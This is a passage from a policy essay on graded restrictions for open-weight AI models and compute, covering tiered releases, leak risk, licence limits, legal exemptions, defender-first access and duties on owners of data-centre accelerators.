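Anyone who justifies a control by the risk of a catastrophe should be able to explain how it would stop the person who might cause one. Customer checks and sales limits mostly would not stop someone whose misuse needs little compute. Withholding the weights of a model that has shown a dangerous ability would do more to stop them, provided that no other developer publishes an equally capable model.

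### Blanket and graded limits

A blanket limit, such as a ban on publishing weights or a licence for every accelerator, makes *B* as large as possible. A graded limit applies the strictest rules where the harm could be greatest. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose graded limits for open-weight models. Most models could remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, developers would either let only verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank does with medical data, or let people use it in a closed environment without handing over the weights. Models that nobody could release safely would stay closed, and Özcan and colleagues accept that this might eventually keep most of the world from using the most capable models.

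With verified downloads, one leak gives everyone the model. If 1,000 researchers each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. A closed environment avoids this risk because the weights stay with the host, but it limits some of the experiments researchers want to run. Licence terms are a poor substitute for either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used one for military work.

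Tiers also need agreement on what counts as safe. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make biological and other weapons, while DeepSeek freely released an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons knowledge, so DeepSeek's model may not have been as dangerous, but if it was, Anthropic's caution achieved little.

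Existing and proposed laws often place lighter duties on open-weight models than on hosted ones. According to ComplexDiscovery, the EU's AI Act excuses open-source developers from two of the four core duties on general-purpose models, unless the model poses systemic risk. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to shut down a hosted model. It would exempt open-weight models because, as thezvi explains, no developer can shut down other people's copies. These exemptions protect small developers and spare them duties they could not fulfil. For the most dangerous models, though, it would make more sense to ask for stronger evidence of safety before an open release, which nobody can reverse, than before a hosted release, which the provider can withdraw.

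Access to compute can also be graded. Cloud providers could verify only customers who want hundreds of chips at once, as discussed in "Customer checks and monitoring by cloud providers". This would spare nearly all students and small firms, but it would not catch misuse on a single server.

Giving defenders access first would make better use of a delay. A developer could give a new model to security teams and the maintainers of important software some months before general release, and cloud companies could reserve servers for organisations under attack. If Hugging Face had been approved before its emergency, it would not have had to search for a model that wouldn't refuse its requests. But someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and a list drawn up by large companies could easily leave out the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. Defenders' accounts would also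 be valuable to attackers, so defenders would need better security than ordinary customers.

Of the possible restrictions, duties on server owners would interfere least with lawful use. A law could require owners of eight or more data-centre accelerators to set up logins, match every job to a known project, and switch off idle machines. The threshold would exempt people with a gaming card at home. The exposed GPUs in Lava's survey belonged to nearly 300 organisations, few enough for a regulator to contact every one. Gomes suggests making platforms liable for the unapproved models they host, and legislators could similarly make owners liable for harm done from a server if they had ignored a warning about it. This would give a careless laboratory a reason to act before an intruder's electricity use shows up on its bill. These rules would not affect a fraud ring that owns its server, and owners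 abroad could ignore them, but no researcher would lose access to a chip or a model.
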